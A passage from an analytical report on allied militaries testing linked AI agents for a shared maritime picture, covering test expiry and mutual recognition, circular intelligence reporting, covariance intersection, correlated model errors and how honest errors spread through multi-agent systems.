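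The researchers removed the variation by rewriting the calculations so that the order stayed the same for every batch size. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, work that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to a second widely used program for running models.

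The fix does not guarantee that two countries' computers will give the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different processor or software version may produce a different result, even if each machine always repeats its own. A and B can therefore get different answers from identical weights if their equipment differs. Server load also matters, so a test on a quiet server may not predict how the agent behaves in a crisis, when every headquarters is using it. Testers should repeat important scenarios under heavy load.

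A partner's agent does not have to produce identical sentences on every machine. The opinion article in Eurasia Review proposes replaying the same mission on each country's equipment while testers vary the load, the processor's power limit and the response time of the agent's tools. They would change one factor at a time to find what causes any difference in behaviour, then change several together. Two agents could choose different but acceptable search routes and both pass. An agent would fail if it gained a permission because a security check had timed out. This standard is sensible because it allows harmless variation and concentrates on the limits the nations have agreed. But an agent that makes the same wrong decision on every machine would pass, so allies still need to check whether its decisions are right.

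### Expiry dates and retests

Test results for an agent should have an expiry date because the agent can change even when its owner does nothing. Richard and colleagues also want a named person or body to be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. They cannot say how long results should stay valid, and they list how much change should trigger a new test as a primary unresolved issue. For the strait, 30 days would be a cautious starting point, which the nations could lengthen if repeated tests showed little change.

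A's staff can look for changes before the date arrives. They could keep an exact copy of the agent as it was when it passed, including its memory, and occasionally give the copy and the working agent the same requests. If their responses start to differ, the working agent's memory may have altered its behaviour. The difference alone does not show which response is right, because the working agent may have learned something useful about the local traffic.

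Approval should end immediately, whatever the date, after events such as a new model version, filter or tool, a change of hardware, or a change in the group's membership. If one of 32 agents changes, it affects 31 pairs and 465 groups of three. In the strait, a new version of B's agent affects both of its connections and the system as a whole, but A and C would not need to repeat their separate tests. Testing a fourth nation's agent alone would not be enough, because it would add three pairs, three groups of three and the full group of four.

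Full retesting after every small update would discourage suppliers from fixing faults. The nations could agree on a short test for minor updates and keep the full programme for larger changes. The short test might have perhaps 60 scenarios, including every one that has caused trouble before. Deciding which changes are minor is difficult, since a one-line alteration to an agent's instructions can affect everything it does.

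### Whether to accept another nation's tests

Nation C could accept A's own test results, repeat the tests, use a joint laboratory or send inspectors. Each method requires A to reveal different information, and C may have to reveal secrets too.

| Method | What A reveals | What C reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A's certificate | The version tested, the conditions and the error rates | Nothing | A may have tested badly, or in unsuitable conditions |
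| Repeat the tests | The agent's answers to C's questions | Its test cases, if A hosts the agent | Every ally pays for the same work |
| Joint laboratory | A working agent and detailed results, to the laboratory's staff | Its test cases, to the same staff | The nations must agree on methods, staff and security |
| Inspection | Design documents, records of runs and perhaps the weights | Its main worries, through the inspectors' questions | A leak would do the most damage |

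A certificate takes little effort to provide and discloses little, but it should include more than a pass mark. ISED recommends that test reports state the purpose, the method, the exact version and settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. Nation A's government has a conflict of interest if it wants its allies to buy the agent. ISED also distinguishes between what testers can tell the public, trusted governments and the developer. Nation A could give Nation C the error rates under a secrecy agreement and keep the pictures that caused the errors for its own engineers.

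Repeating the tests gives C independent evidence, but can expose its test cases. If C sends its pictures to a server in Nation A, A's company could train the agent on them, and the agent would then do better on the test than in the strait. C would therefore need fresh pictures for the next round. Repeating tests also adds work. If each of 32 allies tested every other ally's agent, they would run 992 test programmes, compared with 32 if each tested only its own.

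Inspectors may learn less from the weights than the secrecy around them suggests, since even developers cannot interpret the internal workings of the most advanced models, as Richard and colleagues point out. Inspectors would probably learn more from complete records of test runs, especially the failures, and A could show them these records without handing over the model.

For the strait, a combination of certificates and new trials would work best. Each nation would test its own agent by an agreed method and give its partners a certificate. C would then check A's certificate with 60 new trials. If the agent's true failure rate were 5% instead of the 1% that A reported, C would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A single failure would justify running more trials, but it would not prove A wrong, since an agent with a true rate of 1% would fail at least once in 60 trials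 about 45% of the time.

The three nations would still have to test the whole system together, because a certificate for one agent cannot cover how it behaves with the other two. A joint laboratory is most useful for this. Nation A could bring its agent on its own guarded computer, so the others would see only the messages it exchanged and the results.

### What allies have agreed so far

National testing institutes have agreed on some methods, but mainly for models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. It explains how to choose, run and debug automated tests, and says that people should check automated grading on a representative sample. It does not cover tests of agents, although it says that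 many of its practices apply to them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains that this gap matters because people use complete applications, not models on their own. AISI reports that the network's members agree that whole systems need testing but have yet to settle on the best way to do it.

Agreements between individual countries concentrate on sharing knowledge. Britain and Australia announced one in May, in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026). The pact's aims include exchanging good testing practice and doing joint research, according to the Australian Government's *Australia and UK strengthen partnership*. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of AI security practices, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.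 The text published by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer does not commit either country to accept the other's test results.

Military agreements are similarly cautious. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine includes "joint assurance" in a plan for cooperation on military AI, but the declaration only states an intention. The published accounts of AUKUS trials describe joint testing and mention no rule requiring one partner to accept results another obtained alone. The European Defence Agency's *Test, Validation, and Verification* says that the lack of universal certification standards for autonomous systems leads to inconsistent criteria. GLOBSEC US Foundation adds that NATO and the EU are developing separate testing frameworks, which could diverge.

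NATO has gone furthest in building shared test sites. Its members have promised to find, test and adopt new technology, generally within 24 months. In July, NATO (2026) confirmed that a pilot of shared test ranges was under way. The range in Latvia held its first test campaign for drones and defences against them on 9–13 March, and NATO (2026) counted five pilot ranges at the time. The Atlantic Council's *Innovation ranges* reports that the testing cycle should take no more than a year after someone identifies a possible solution.

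NATO also tests equipment from different makers together. In August, 650 people from 24 nations took part in an exercise in Latvia that linked sensors, jammers and command systems against drones. Eurasia Review's *NATO Exercise Highlights Integration Of Counter-Drone Systems* reports that the common language used in the exercise had connected more than 70 systems in earlier trials. This experience is useful for testing linked agents, but the language carries sensor data in an agreed form, while agents also send each other free text.

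The nearest thing to mutual recognition is a planned NATO "innovation badge", initially for counter-drone systems. According to UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge*, a system would get a score from one to ten for each use, such as protecting a convoy or a border. Observers from the other test ranges attend each test so that a score means the same in Latvia as in Italy. The badge is meant to let a country buy a system without repeating the whole evaluation, but NATO officials call it an assurance mark, not a certification.

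NATO expected to start the first badge pilot in September 2026, with a few systems and uses. Each badge applies to the configuration the range tested, and a significant change reduces its validity. When UK Defence Journal asked whether a company would have to start again after every update, an official said that minor updates might keep the badge but that the members were still negotiating the rules. Those rules will be harder to write for an agent, whose memory can change every day without an update.

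## Combining reports from agents that may share a source

Even if C's staff know from testing how often each agent is wrong, they still have to decide how much to believe when several agents agree. Agreement is strong evidence if the agents make their mistakes independently, but weak evidence if a single mistake could have produced all the reports.

### Three reports or one

Suppose the staff think there is a 10% chance that a certain ship is carrying mines, which is odds of 1 to 9. A report then says that it is. Such a report is four times likelier to arrive if the ship has mines than if it doesn't, so it multiplies the odds by four. Three independent reports of this quality have the following effect:

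- after one report: 4 to 9, or 31%
- after two reports: 16 to 9, or 64%
- after three reports: 64 to 9, or 88%

If the second and third reports only repeat the first, they would have arrived whether or not there were mines on board. They therefore multiply the odds by one, and the chance that the ship is a minelayer stays at 31%. Staff who count the reports as independent will think it is almost certainly one, when it is more than twice as likely to be harmless.

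Secrecy makes this mistake easy, as it did with the mislabelled fishing boat. A harbour clerk tells Nation A's intelligence service that the ship has loaded mines, and A passes the story to B on condition that B protects the source. A's agent reports to C that a reliable contact saw the mines. B's agent reports that intelligence points to a dangerous cargo. C's own attaché hears the story from an officer in B's navy over dinner and reports it too. All three reports leave out the clerk and use different wording, so C's orchestrator calculates 88%. A's officers would recognise their own story in B's report, but they may not be allowed to read it.

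### The Niger documents

Intelligence officers use the term "circular reporting" when one claim arrives by several routes and so appears to be independently confirmed. A well-documented case is the claim that Iraq tried to buy uranium from Niger. According to the US Senate intelligence committee's report of July 2004, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports between October 2001 and March 2002 describing such a deal. In October 2002 the US embassy in Rome obtained documents that appeared to record it. The next month a French official told American diplomats that France also believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger.

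The French assessment could easily have passed for confirmation by another ally. The committee found that Washington learned only on 4 March 2003 that the French had based it on the same documents. Three days later the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. In 2005 a US presidential commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, concluded that the earlier reports from the foreign service had also come from the forgeries.

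By contrast, Britain's Butler Review, also from July 2004, found that the British government had several different sources on an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999 and had not seen the forged documents when it made its assessment. The review did not identify those sources, so outsiders cannot judge how independent they were. The inquiries therefore establish a shared origin for the French assessment and the foreign service's reports, but not for every allied claim about Niger. American officials already had the documents in November 2002, so if they had compared origins with the French then, they might have found the overlap four months earlier.

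### What C can learn from the reports alone

In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) measured how fast false confidence grows as estimates from the same source are added. A small language model repeatedly estimated a firm's revenue from an invented company memo, and a program combined the estimates as if they were independent. With one estimate, the program's 95% range contained the true figure 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the range was so narrow that it contained the true figure only 26% of the time.

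Reading the reports more carefully cannot reliably show whether they share a source, as Bara proves with a simple example. Two reports each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds, and the answer in both is yes. The probability that yes is correct is 70% if the second report copies the first, and about 84% if the two are independent. The reports look identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports will be wrong by at least seven percentage points in one case.

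Similar wording is weak evidence that reports share a source. Bara used a program that estimated the number of sources by grouping reports with similar text. A deliberately artificial change of style shifted its estimate by 1.4 on average, while raising the true number of sources from one to four shifted it by only 0.04. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested a program for detecting copied news, which linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original article but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Agents in the strait rewrite much of what they pass on, so text matching would miss the reports that matter most.

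Telling the orchestrator that the reports share a source helps if its model is good enough. Metales and colleagues showed several models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when it saw one report and 90% when it saw three identical reprints. When a note explained that all three came from the same wire story, phi4 still accepted 82%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none.

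More recent models can also handle partial overlap, as when two analysts study the same blurred photograph. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models sets of six reports, three from each of two sources, and stated the reports' reliability and the correlation between reports from the same source. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.7 independent ones at a correlation of 0.3, and 1.3 at a correlation of 0.6. When the prompt grouped the reports by source, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct probability in at least 2,970 of 2,976 cases.

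An instruction to count each source only once made these two models less accurate. When reports with the same source label had independent errors, the typical error under this instruction was about 21 percentage points. C should therefore give its orchestrator the best available estimate of the overlap and let it calculate, but the reports' owners may be keeping the overlap secret.

### Combining reports cautiously

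C can also combine the reports using covariance intersection, a rule that avoids double-counting shared information however much the reports overlap. Engineers use it to track vehicles with several sensors.

Suppose A's drone and B's radar both estimate where a ship is. The variance of an estimate is its average squared error, so a variance of 100 square metres means a typical error of 10 metres. A's estimate has a variance of 100 from east to west and 900 from north to south, and B's has the reverse. If the errors are independent, C adds the inverses of the variances. From east to west this gives:

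1/P = 1/100 + 1/900, so P = 90

The result is also 90 from north to south. Covariance intersection first gives the estimates weights that add up to one:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P × (w × x₁/P₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/P₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimated positions, P₁ and P₂ are their variances, and x and P are the combined position and variance. In the general form, P is a matrix that covers all directions at once. With equal weights the example becomes:

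1/P = 0.5/100 + 0.5/900, so P = 180

Both methods put the ship in the same place, but they give the staff different estimates of the error. If the drone's and radar's errors are correlated, the true variance could be as high as 144 along either axis and 180 along a diagonal. A stated variance of 90 would then be too low, while 180 is high enough for any possible correlation.

The result is guaranteed to be safe only if neither input understates its own uncertainty, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains. The rule also cannot help if A's drone has found the wrong ship. Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025) prove in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* that, for two estimates with no systematic error, no other safe linear rule gives a smaller uncertainty.

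However, *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method pessimistic because it treats all the data as fully correlated. If both estimates in the example had a variance of 100 in every direction, the combined variance would also be 100, so the second report would add nothing. That is correct if the second report repeats the first, but two independent estimates would justify a variance of 50. In that case, the method would double the area a patrol boat has to search.

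C could treat the mine reports in the same way by giving them weights that add up to one. Three reports would then multiply the odds by four in total, and the suspicion would stop at 31%. The staff would avoid double counting, but their suspicion would stay at 31% even if three people really had seen the mines.

The combined estimate can be more precise if the agents know even partly how much of their error is shared. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) builds on a version of covariance intersection that separates the part of an error that may be shared from the part known to be independent. If A and B could guarantee that three-quarters of each variance came from independent noise in their own sensors, the basic split method would give a combined variance of about 113 instead of 180. They could guarantee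 this without revealing how the sensors work.

C can also check its assumptions afterwards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends comparing actual errors with predicted ones and treating a persistent gap as a sign of an overlooked correlation or a faulty error model. If the areas that should contain ships 95% of the time often don't, C is probably too confident.

### Revealing a shared origin without revealing the source

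The owners can tell C that two reports have the same origin without revealing that origin. The simplest method is to give each original observation a long random number, which every report based on it must include. A's system would create the number when the clerk speaks, and the reports from A's and B's agents would both contain it. C could see that the numbers match but would learn nothing about the clerk from them.

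Each observation should have its own number, even when several come from the same informant. If all the clerk's reports had the same number, C could collect them for months and work out which office they came from.

The attaché's report has no number because the attaché heard the information over dinner, where nobody mentioned one. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) sensibly proposes that two claims confirm each other only if both have recognised origins that do not overlap. Under this rule, the attaché's report could not count as confirmation until somebody traced its origin.

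Random numbers also fail if A and B have each recruited the clerk without knowing about the other, because each would create its own number for the clerk. They could check for shared informants by comparing their lists under encryption, as they might compare secret watch lists. But a match would reveal to B that one of its informants also works for A. Bara suggests cryptographic proofs that two reports have separate origins, but leaves their design as an open problem. He also points out that participants have a motive to hide a shared origin, because independent reports carry more weight.

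A trusted group of two or three officers from each nation, with permission to see the sources, could count the independent reports and tell C only the number. They might notice that two informants had heard the story from the same sailor, which no identifier would show. However, they would be slow, and a leak from their office could expose every source they had reviewed.

| Method | What C learns | What it can miss | Main cost |
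|---|---|---|---|
| Random number for each observation | Whether two reports use the same observation | An informant whom two nations recruited separately | Every agent must preserve the number |
| Encrypted comparison of sources | Whether two nations share a source | Different informants who repeat the same rumour | A match reveals something to both owners |
| Trusted body | How many reports are independent | Anything the owners withhold from it | Delay, and the damage a leak would do |
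| Cautious combination | Nothing about the sources | Genuine confirmation | Slower or weaker conclusions |

For the strait, C should combine reports cautiously by default and give them more weight when their numbers show separate origins. The trusted body could review the few cases where staff are considering a serious step, such as boarding a ship.

### Different models, same mistakes

These methods trace where evidence came from, but agents may also misread separate evidence in the same way. For example, A's drone and C's patrol boat could photograph a ship from opposite sides, and both nations' agents could mistake a stack of fish traps on it for mines because their models were trained on similar pictures.

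The research on this is civilian and mostly uses written questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

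This pattern continued in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation:

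n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

As a rough guide, three agents with such correlated errors would raise the suspected probability of mines from 10% to about 44%, even if each had its own evidence. The formula describes how much information the votes contain and does not predict how often the majority will be right. The correlation hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, so difficult questions alone do not explain it.

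Larger panels gain little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although for 98% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

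These correlations don't apply directly to ship detectors, so the three nations would have to measure their own by showing all three agents the same pictures of known ships and counting how often they make the same mistakes.

### One common model or several

If different models share so many mistakes, allies have less reason to use a variety of them. A common model, which Lynch favours in Military Times's account, is more consistent, so if A's and B's agents disagree about a ship, the staff can look for the reason in the pictures, settings or equipment. It is also easier to test, because allies could pool many of their results.

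Copies of one model share even more mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. On the main set of questions, the errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when both came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By the formula above, three copies of one model count as about 1.1 independent reports, and three different models count as about 1.4, which is better but still far short of three.

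Agents that share a model may also be worse at catching each other's mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model is more likely to adopt another system's wrong answer if that answer resembles an error the model tends to make itself. If C's orchestrator ran on the same model as A's agent, it might accept the fish traps as mines for the same reason A's agent did. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call such shared weaknesses "monoculture collapse" and list them among six main ways that groups of agents fail.

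Separate evidence matters more than separate models. When Bara gave the same small model 16 different memos instead of one, treating its estimates as independent did almost no harm, since the 95% range contained the true figure 93% of the time. Allies could therefore reasonably use one model to read different sensors if they had checked it for systematic errors. For a second opinion on the same picture, they should use a different model or an officer.

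Buying that second model from another company does not guarantee different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared patterns in the text that 38 models wrote. A measure of shared wrong answers was about half as high for the pairs with the least similar patterns as for the pairs with the most similar. The comparison needs only the models' outputs, so allies could use it to shortlist candidates without seeing their weights. But the link was modest, so the final choice should depend on the mistakes the candidates make with real pictures of ships.

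The best second model may be a weaker one. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller, openly available ones. But a majority vote of six leading and five smaller models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. C could therefore have an officer look at the picture whenever a small detector disagrees with the main agents, but it should not give the detector an equal vote.

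## How an honest error spreads through linked agents

Agents with similar training may make the same mistake at the same time. Linked agents can also pass a single mistake from one to the next, even without any enemy action. Haze on a camera or a badly chosen word is enough, because the next agent usually treats what it receives as information from a partner.

### What can happen to a mistake

Suppose the clock on B's radar runs two minutes fast. B's agent reports a ship's position with the wrong time, and C's orchestrator copies the report into the common picture. The error stays the same size when copied, so a ship moving at 12 knots is 0.4 nautical miles from where the officers think it is.

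An error grows when a later agent builds on it. If B's agent gets the ship's course wrong by five degrees and C's orchestrator uses that course to predict the ship's position in an hour, the prediction will be off by about one nautical mile. A later agent can also enlarge an error by adding detail, such as a name for a ship that nobody has identified.

A later agent may instead correct the error. C's orchestrator could compare the radar track with the position the ship broadcasts, detect the mismatch and send B a query about it.

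Reports can also contradict each other when no agent has made a mistake. Suppose A's agent reports no large ships in Sector 7, while B's agent reports two. Both reports are correct, because A's agent counts ships over 100 metres as large and B's agent counts ships over 50 metres. Retesting either agent would reveal no fault. The nations have to agree on a definition, or the orchestrator has to detect the conflict before it combines the reports.

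### Two simple models

The simplest model treats each step as either right or wrong and assumes that one wrong step spoils the result. If six steps are each 95% reliable and fail independently, the chance that all six succeed is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

About one report in four therefore contains an error. A check that catches and corrects 80% of the errors at each step lowers the failure rate per step from 5% to 1%:

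0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94

The check also must not spoil correct work. If it spoils 1% of the correct steps, the whole chain succeeds only 89% of the time. If it spoils more than about 4%, the chain would do better without the check.

The other model gives an error a size, which each agent multiplies. Over five steps, multipliers of 0.8 and 1.2 have very different effects:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49

The first chain leaves a third of the original error, and the second makes it about two and a half times as large. Even the first chain always has some error if its agents make new mistakes. If each agent adds one unit of error, the total settles at 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five units.

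These multipliers are invented. To use the model, someone has to measure how real agents respond to errors. Linked agents also rarely form a simple line.

### REPA

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, describe a method for measuring those responses, called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). It works as follows:

1. The researchers run a group of agents on the same question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, and keep everything else the same.
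2. A separate language model, the observer, compares what each agent received and wrote in the two runs. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 for factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.
3. From many such pairs, a program estimates how strongly differences in earlier messages affect each agent's input, and how strongly differences in the input affect its output.
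4. The program combines these estimates in the order in which the agents work. It uses each agent's predicted output to predict the input of the next.

After this, REPA needs only the size of the first difference to predict the last one. For each agent, the calculation is:

input difference = A × incoming differences

output difference = M × input difference

A and M are tables of multipliers because one kind of error can produce another. With only one kind of error, each table is a few numbers. Suppose a blurred photograph causes a difference of 0.4 in the input of A's agent, and the agent halves it to 0.2. B's agent receives the full 0.2 and multiplies it by 1.5, giving 0.3. C's orchestrator gives A's and B's reports equal weight, so its input differs by 0.25. It multiplies this by 0.8, giving a final difference of 0.2. If B's multiplier were 0.5, the final difference would be 0.12. The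 calculation therefore also helps engineers decide which agent to improve.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a debate and a hierarchy. The main tests used questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. REPA ranked the test conditions by how strongly each would respond to an error, and its ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 means the same order. A simpler method, which predicted the last difference directly from the first, reached 0.47.

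REPA was only slightly better than the simpler method at predicting the size of the final difference. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26. It can therefore help engineers choose the less vulnerable of two arrangements, but it does not give the chance of a wrong answer. Its rankings were less reliable for some subjects than for others, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten sets of questions.

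In an exploratory test, the researchers disabled one agent and used REPA to find it. REPA identified the agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that used each agent's change without accounting for what that agent had received from others.

The study has two important limits for allies. It covered only Qwen models, and Yu and colleagues leave groups of different kinds of agents to future work. The researchers also gave the observer behind the main predictions notes on which error they had inserted. They told it not to treat the notes as evidence, but the notes may still have influenced its scores.

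If the method works for mixed groups, it could suit allies who keep their models secret. Yu and colleagues found that about 100 measurements per agent was practical. Nation A could take these measurements itself and give C only the multipliers. A high multiplier would still reveal a weakness, and the figures would go out of date as the agent's memory changed.

### Whether later agents correct earlier ones

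Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied errors that models made by themselves. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from DNA to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how poorly the evidence supported it.

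In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. This amounts to a multiplier of about 0.8 at each of the two hand-offs. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The researchers' record of individual claims helps explain why:

| What happened to the claim at the next agent | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error stayed as it was | 21.3% |
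| The agent weakened the error | 19.4% |
| The agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The agent made the error worse | 7.3% |
| The agent distorted or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| The agent changed its meaning | 1.6% |

An agent can lower its error score by writing less, but in the strait it might leave out the warning that a report rests on a guess.

Part of the improvement also came from the choice of models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer in the main experiment, and that LLaMA 3, which had the lowest error score, always wrote the last one in three-agent chains. In a separate test of model order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when GPT-5.3 answered first. Chains that ended with LLaMA 3 scored 0.263 and 0.271. Revision therefore appears to account for a little over half of the improvement, and the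 last model for the rest. Jamshidi and colleagues planned tests with longer chains and inserted errors, but report no results for them.

A single agent that could look up documents had an accuracy of 0.815, higher than the chain's. Checking the source once may improve factual accuracy more than rewriting the text twice.

### Team structure

Agents can work separately, talk to each other directly or report to an orchestrator. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared these arrangements on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and web research. Each arrangement had the same tools and a similar computing budget.

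| Arrangement | Average success |
|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% |
| Separate agents, with their answers joined but not compared | 37.0% |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% |
| An orchestrator with subordinate agents | 46.3% |
| An orchestrator, with some direct links between agents | 45.2% |

The separate agents did worst because nothing in their arrangement could catch a mistake. On average, an orchestrator did no better than one agent, but results varied greatly by task. The orchestrator raised success from 35% to 63% in financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. In a planning game where each move depended on the last, it lowered success from 57% to 28%. Searching four sectors at once is more like the financial task, while following one ship through a series of decisions is more like the game.

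The study's best-known figures are that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. These are estimates of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. They cannot be ratios of failed tasks, because one agent already failed 53% of the time, so even a team that always failed would less than double that rate. Kim and colleagues put the increase in task failures at a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) repeats the larger figures, although it also proves that n agents with independent errors can raise the chance of failure by a factor of at most n.

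Another experiment suggests that a central agent makes errors spread further. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, inserted one false claim into groups of agents and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. When all messages went through a central agent, the claim reached every agent. It reached 98% of agents when all of them were linked to each other, 92% in a layered arrangement, and 82% when agents in the same layer could also talk to each other.

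Kim and colleagues counted completed tasks, while Xie and colleagues measured how far a claim spread. The orchestrator in Kim's study compared its subordinates' work before combining it, but a central agent that accepts a false claim can pass it to everyone. Yu and colleagues' results fit both findings. A factual error in material that all the agents received lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, whereas an error given to one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4. C's orchestrator can stop A's mistake if it compares the report with other evidence, but if it puts the mistake in the common picture, all three agents receive it.

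Kim and colleagues also tested 13 teams that mixed models, which are closer to an alliance. Those under an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while those that debated scored 2.0 points higher. The test used a single set of web-research tasks, so it gives allies little reason to choose debate over an orchestrator.

### Failures between separate owners

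The list of 14 failures that Richard and colleagues recommend to testers is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they developed it from 150 recorded runs with help from human experts, and released more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven software frameworks. MAST groups the failures into poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of the task. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches these groups to checks on each agent's instructions, the hand-offs and the test for completion, respectively. The mistake over yesterday's tanker belongs mainly in the third group, because the completion test was blank.

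Later work with newer models also points to checking as a weakness. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), an agent wrongly approved a faulty result in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. A run with more faults gives an agent more to approve wrongly, so this difference does not prove that better checking would have made the failed runs succeed. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes MAST's conclusion that better models will not remove all these failures, because organisations of capable individuals can fail too.

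MAST and the list of failures by Reid and colleagues both focus on agents that work for one owner. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had a different owner, private files and its own permissions. The agents could communicate only by message, much like the three in the strait, and used recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

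No agent in these runs went back to a source to test a partner's factual claim. Some noticed a contradiction but did nothing useful about it. One shopping agent read that a product would be back in stock in 18 days, saw a warehouse list that showed units available, and still gave up on the purchase. Checks happened only where the system forced them, for example by comparing two results automatically.

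Lead agents also reported documents as "not provided" when they had never asked the partner that held them. In the strait, C's orchestrator could make the same error by writing "no photograph available" without asking A. Pairs of agents that filed matching records had first compared their wording line by line. The same check would reveal that A and B use "large" differently. Shekkizhar and colleagues used software to label most of the runs, and their results establish which failures occur but not how often.

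The main lesson of these civilian experiments for armed forces is that engineers should not expect an agent to question a partner's report unless something makes it do so. The rates measured in the experiments do not apply to military systems. Researchers usually knew the right answer, and most of the errors were false statements in text. In the strait, errors may start in a camera or a clock, and it may be days before anyone knows the truth. Military systems also have protections that many of the experiments lacked, such as fixed message formats and trained officers.

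### How a guess becomes a confirmation

At 05:52, in mist, A's drone photographs a ship above an undersea cable. Only the hull and a crane at the stern are visible. A's agent estimates a 60% chance that it is a survey ship, but writes "Survey ship in Sector 6".

B's agent has a radar track in the same place. Its list of expected traffic includes one survey ship, the *Marlin*, and it estimates that any survey ship there has an 80% chance of being the *Marlin*, so it adds the name to its track. The chance that the name is right is only 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, but B's agent has no record that A's report was a guess.

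C's orchestrator receives both reports and tells the staff: "*Marlin* confirmed by drone and radar." The *Marlin* has permission to work over the cable, so the officers do not send a patrol boat. The ship is actually a salvage vessel that nobody expected. The orchestrator treated B's name for the ship as independent evidence for A's sighting, although B's agent took the ship's type from A.

*Lost in Communication* calls this kind of loss "vanishing uncertainty", because the doubt weakens as information passes from the agent that produces it to the agent that uses it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a chain of forecasting agents, where the later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

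The confidence field in C's search form might not have helped, because A's agent could have used it, as with the tanker, to report only how sure it was that a ship was there. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a number may be passed on in a hand-off while its link to what it describes is lost. The form needs a "basis" field for each claim, stating whether the agent observed or inferred it, and from what.

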